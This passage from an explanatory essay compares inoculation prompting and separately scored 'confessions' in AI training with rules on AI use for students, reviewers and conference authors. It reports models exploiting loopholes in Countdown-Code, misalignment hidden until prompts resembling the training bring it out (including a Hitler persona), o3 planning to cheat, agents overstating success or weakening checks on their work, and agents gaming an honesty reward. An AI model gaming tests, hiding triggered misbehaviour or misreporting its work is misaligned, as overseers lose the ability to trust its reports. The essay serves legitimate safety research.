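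Inoculation prompting worked better. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction in broader misconduct as substantial. MacDiarmid and colleagues still recommend the technique only alongside other defences, and researchers do not fully understand why it works. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that the permission ties the bad behaviour to an unusual prompt that ordinary users never write. It also proposes a related method that labels training examples by how they are evaluated, so that the model can learn how its behaviour should change under stricter evaluation. This method has so far been tested only in the paper's two small experiments.

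*Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic game in which a model can change its own target, shows that models can behave very differently in training and in use. During training, the researchers added a line that encouraged two small models to use the loophole, and the models did so in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the line, the cheating almost disappeared.

The figures also show that permission has a drawback, because a model that passes nearly every exercise by changing the target gets little practice at arithmetic. Inoculation can limit what else the model learns from an exploit, but the exploit still replaces honest work in training. A developer who wants the model to get better at the task still has to fix the reward.

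Testing a model without the permission may also miss misconduct that other prompts would bring out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which had earlier been found to prevent emergent misalignment in ordinary tests. They then gave the model harmless instructions, such as one to seek the truth. It misbehaved under several of them, but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

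Another experiment trained models on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when a question had the same format as the training examples. Of ten models trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, four never called themselves Hitler, and three did so in at most 1 per cent of answers. But when the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, brought the persona out in many answers. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it brought the persona out.

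The wording of the permission matters in milder cases too. After training on insecure code described as being for teaching, GPT-4.1 behaved well in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when questions came with a similar description. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3 per cent.

Most of these experiments trained models on answers written by other models, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues so also trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers. This removed the misconduct under harmless and opposite instructions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6 per cent of answers were still misaligned, down from 21.6 per cent with another model's answers. Including the model's written reasoning in the training data also helped, but did not solve the problem. The risk for a system like Anthropic's is therefore probably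 smaller than the most dramatic results suggest.

Diluting faulty training data with ordinary examples has the same weakness as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. The model looked almost perfectly behaved in standard tests, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, but it misbehaved 25 per cent of the time when asked to format its answers like code. Developers should test any remedy with prompts that resemble the faulty training as well as with ordinary ones.

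### Permission for students and authors

A similar argument applies to people. If a course bans chatbots but most students use them and get good marks, those students practise breaking rules without consequences. Some may carry the habit into exams or jobs. If the course allows chatbots, the same students are following the rules and have less reason to think of themselves as cheats.

A university could test this by allowing AI in some randomly chosen sections of a course and banning it in others, then giving every student the same chance to cheat on something unrelated, for example by letting them report their own quiz scores. If permission works like inoculation, students from the sections that allowed AI should cheat less. If it makes all rules look negotiable, they should cheat more. Comparing how much AI the two groups use would not test this, because using AI counts as cheating in only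 one of them.

The pupils in the Turkish trial had permission to use ChatGPT, so using it was not dishonest, but those with the ordinary version still learned less, and their practice scores did not reflect this. Peer review may be different, because the conference wants a sound review and does not need the reviewer to learn anything. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports a study of 24,661 submissions in which scores under ICML's two policies on AI use differed by only 0.002 points. However, some reviewers broke the stricter policy, and the reviews could have differed in usefulness even though the average scores were similar.

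The largest difference between schools and AI training is that a developer can withdraw the permission completely. The finished model is given a prompt without the permission and has no memory of the training sessions. A student who used chatbots for a year with her teacher's approval remembers that approval and may reasonably think it applies to the next course. Schools can set clear boundaries, such as allowing AI in homework and banning it in exams, but they rely on students to notice and accept the change.

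### Declarations and confessions

Permission also makes it easier to ask authors how they used AI. They lose little by answering if they were free to use it, because their answer isn't evidence that they broke a rule.

NeurIPS required authors to declare their AI use and confirm that they had followed the rules. The chairs decided they could not rely on these declarations because so many papers seemed to break the rules, but they still took the declarations into account. Papers with a Pangram score between 50 and 80 per cent were normally kept in review if their authors had declared some AI use, and removed if their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. About 300 papers scored at least 50 per cent and faced neither rejection nor a request for evidence.

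Honesty was the better choice for those authors, but a declaration brought no such protection above 80 per cent, so the heaviest users had the least to gain from being honest. The chairs published the cut-offs only after authors had submitted, so the cut-offs could not have influenced that year's declarations. They may influence next year's, because an author who expects to score 85 per cent now knows that declaring her AI use will not protect her paper.

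An amnesty gives people who have already broken a rule a reason to admit it. A university might let students admit to AI-written coursework before a certain date without facing a misconduct charge. If they keep their marks, the amnesty rewards gaming, and later students may cheat in the hope of another amnesty. If they lose their marks, only those who expect to be caught have much reason to come forward. A compromise is to cancel the original mark and let them earn a new one by redoing the work under supervision.

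Developers can avoid much of this dilemma by scoring the work and the disclosure separately. After each attempt, the model writes a report on whether it took a shortcut, and a second reward depends only on whether the report is accurate. OpenAI calls these reports confessions. This approach works only if an honest admission does not reduce the reward for the original task.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that passing the task by an exploit earns 1 and that a report the checker believes to be accurate earns h. The checker sees through a false denial with probability d, in which case the report earns nothing. The model's average total is then:

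| | Admits the exploit | Denies the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| An admission cancels the task reward | h | 1 + (1 − d)h |
| An admission leaves the task reward alone | 1 + h | 1 + (1 − d)h |

In the first row, admitting the exploit is the better choice only if dh is greater than 1. For example, if the checker catches a fifth of false denials, an accurate report has to be worth more than five times as much as the task. In the second row, admitting it is the better choice if the checker catches any false denials.

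Scoring confessions separately leaves the reward for the exploit unchanged, so confessions cannot replace a better reward function. But the developer can use them to find and fix the faulty test before the next training run, or to decide which of a finished model's answers need a closer look. If she instead subtracts reward from each attempt in which the model admits to the exploit, the first row of the table applies.

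The developer also needs to know the truth in some cases, or she cannot tell accurate reports from false ones. Planted loopholes, like the one in *Countdown-Code*, can give her such cases. But a report that is accurate about planted loopholes might still leave out stranger exploits she has never thought of.

Models often know enough to report honestly, as METR found when it questioned o3 about its plan to cheat. But they do not always volunteer what they know without a reason to be candid. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions involved flagrant or highly consequential cases.

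A reward for disclosure can itself be gamed. A model could admit to shortcuts it never took. Agents in the Anthropic run mentioned earlier similarly gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The disclosure reward therefore has to penalise false admissions as well as false denials. Authors might do something similar if a vague statement about AI use protected them from rejection, since everyone would have a reason to include one.

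Institutions cannot separate the two scores as cleanly as a developer can, because a marker who reads that a chatbot helped with an essay may mark it down without meaning to. They could come closer by withholding declarations from reviewers until after the decision and promising to use them only to improve the rules, but authors would have to believe that promise. In training, the separation works through the rewards, whether or not the model has been told about it.
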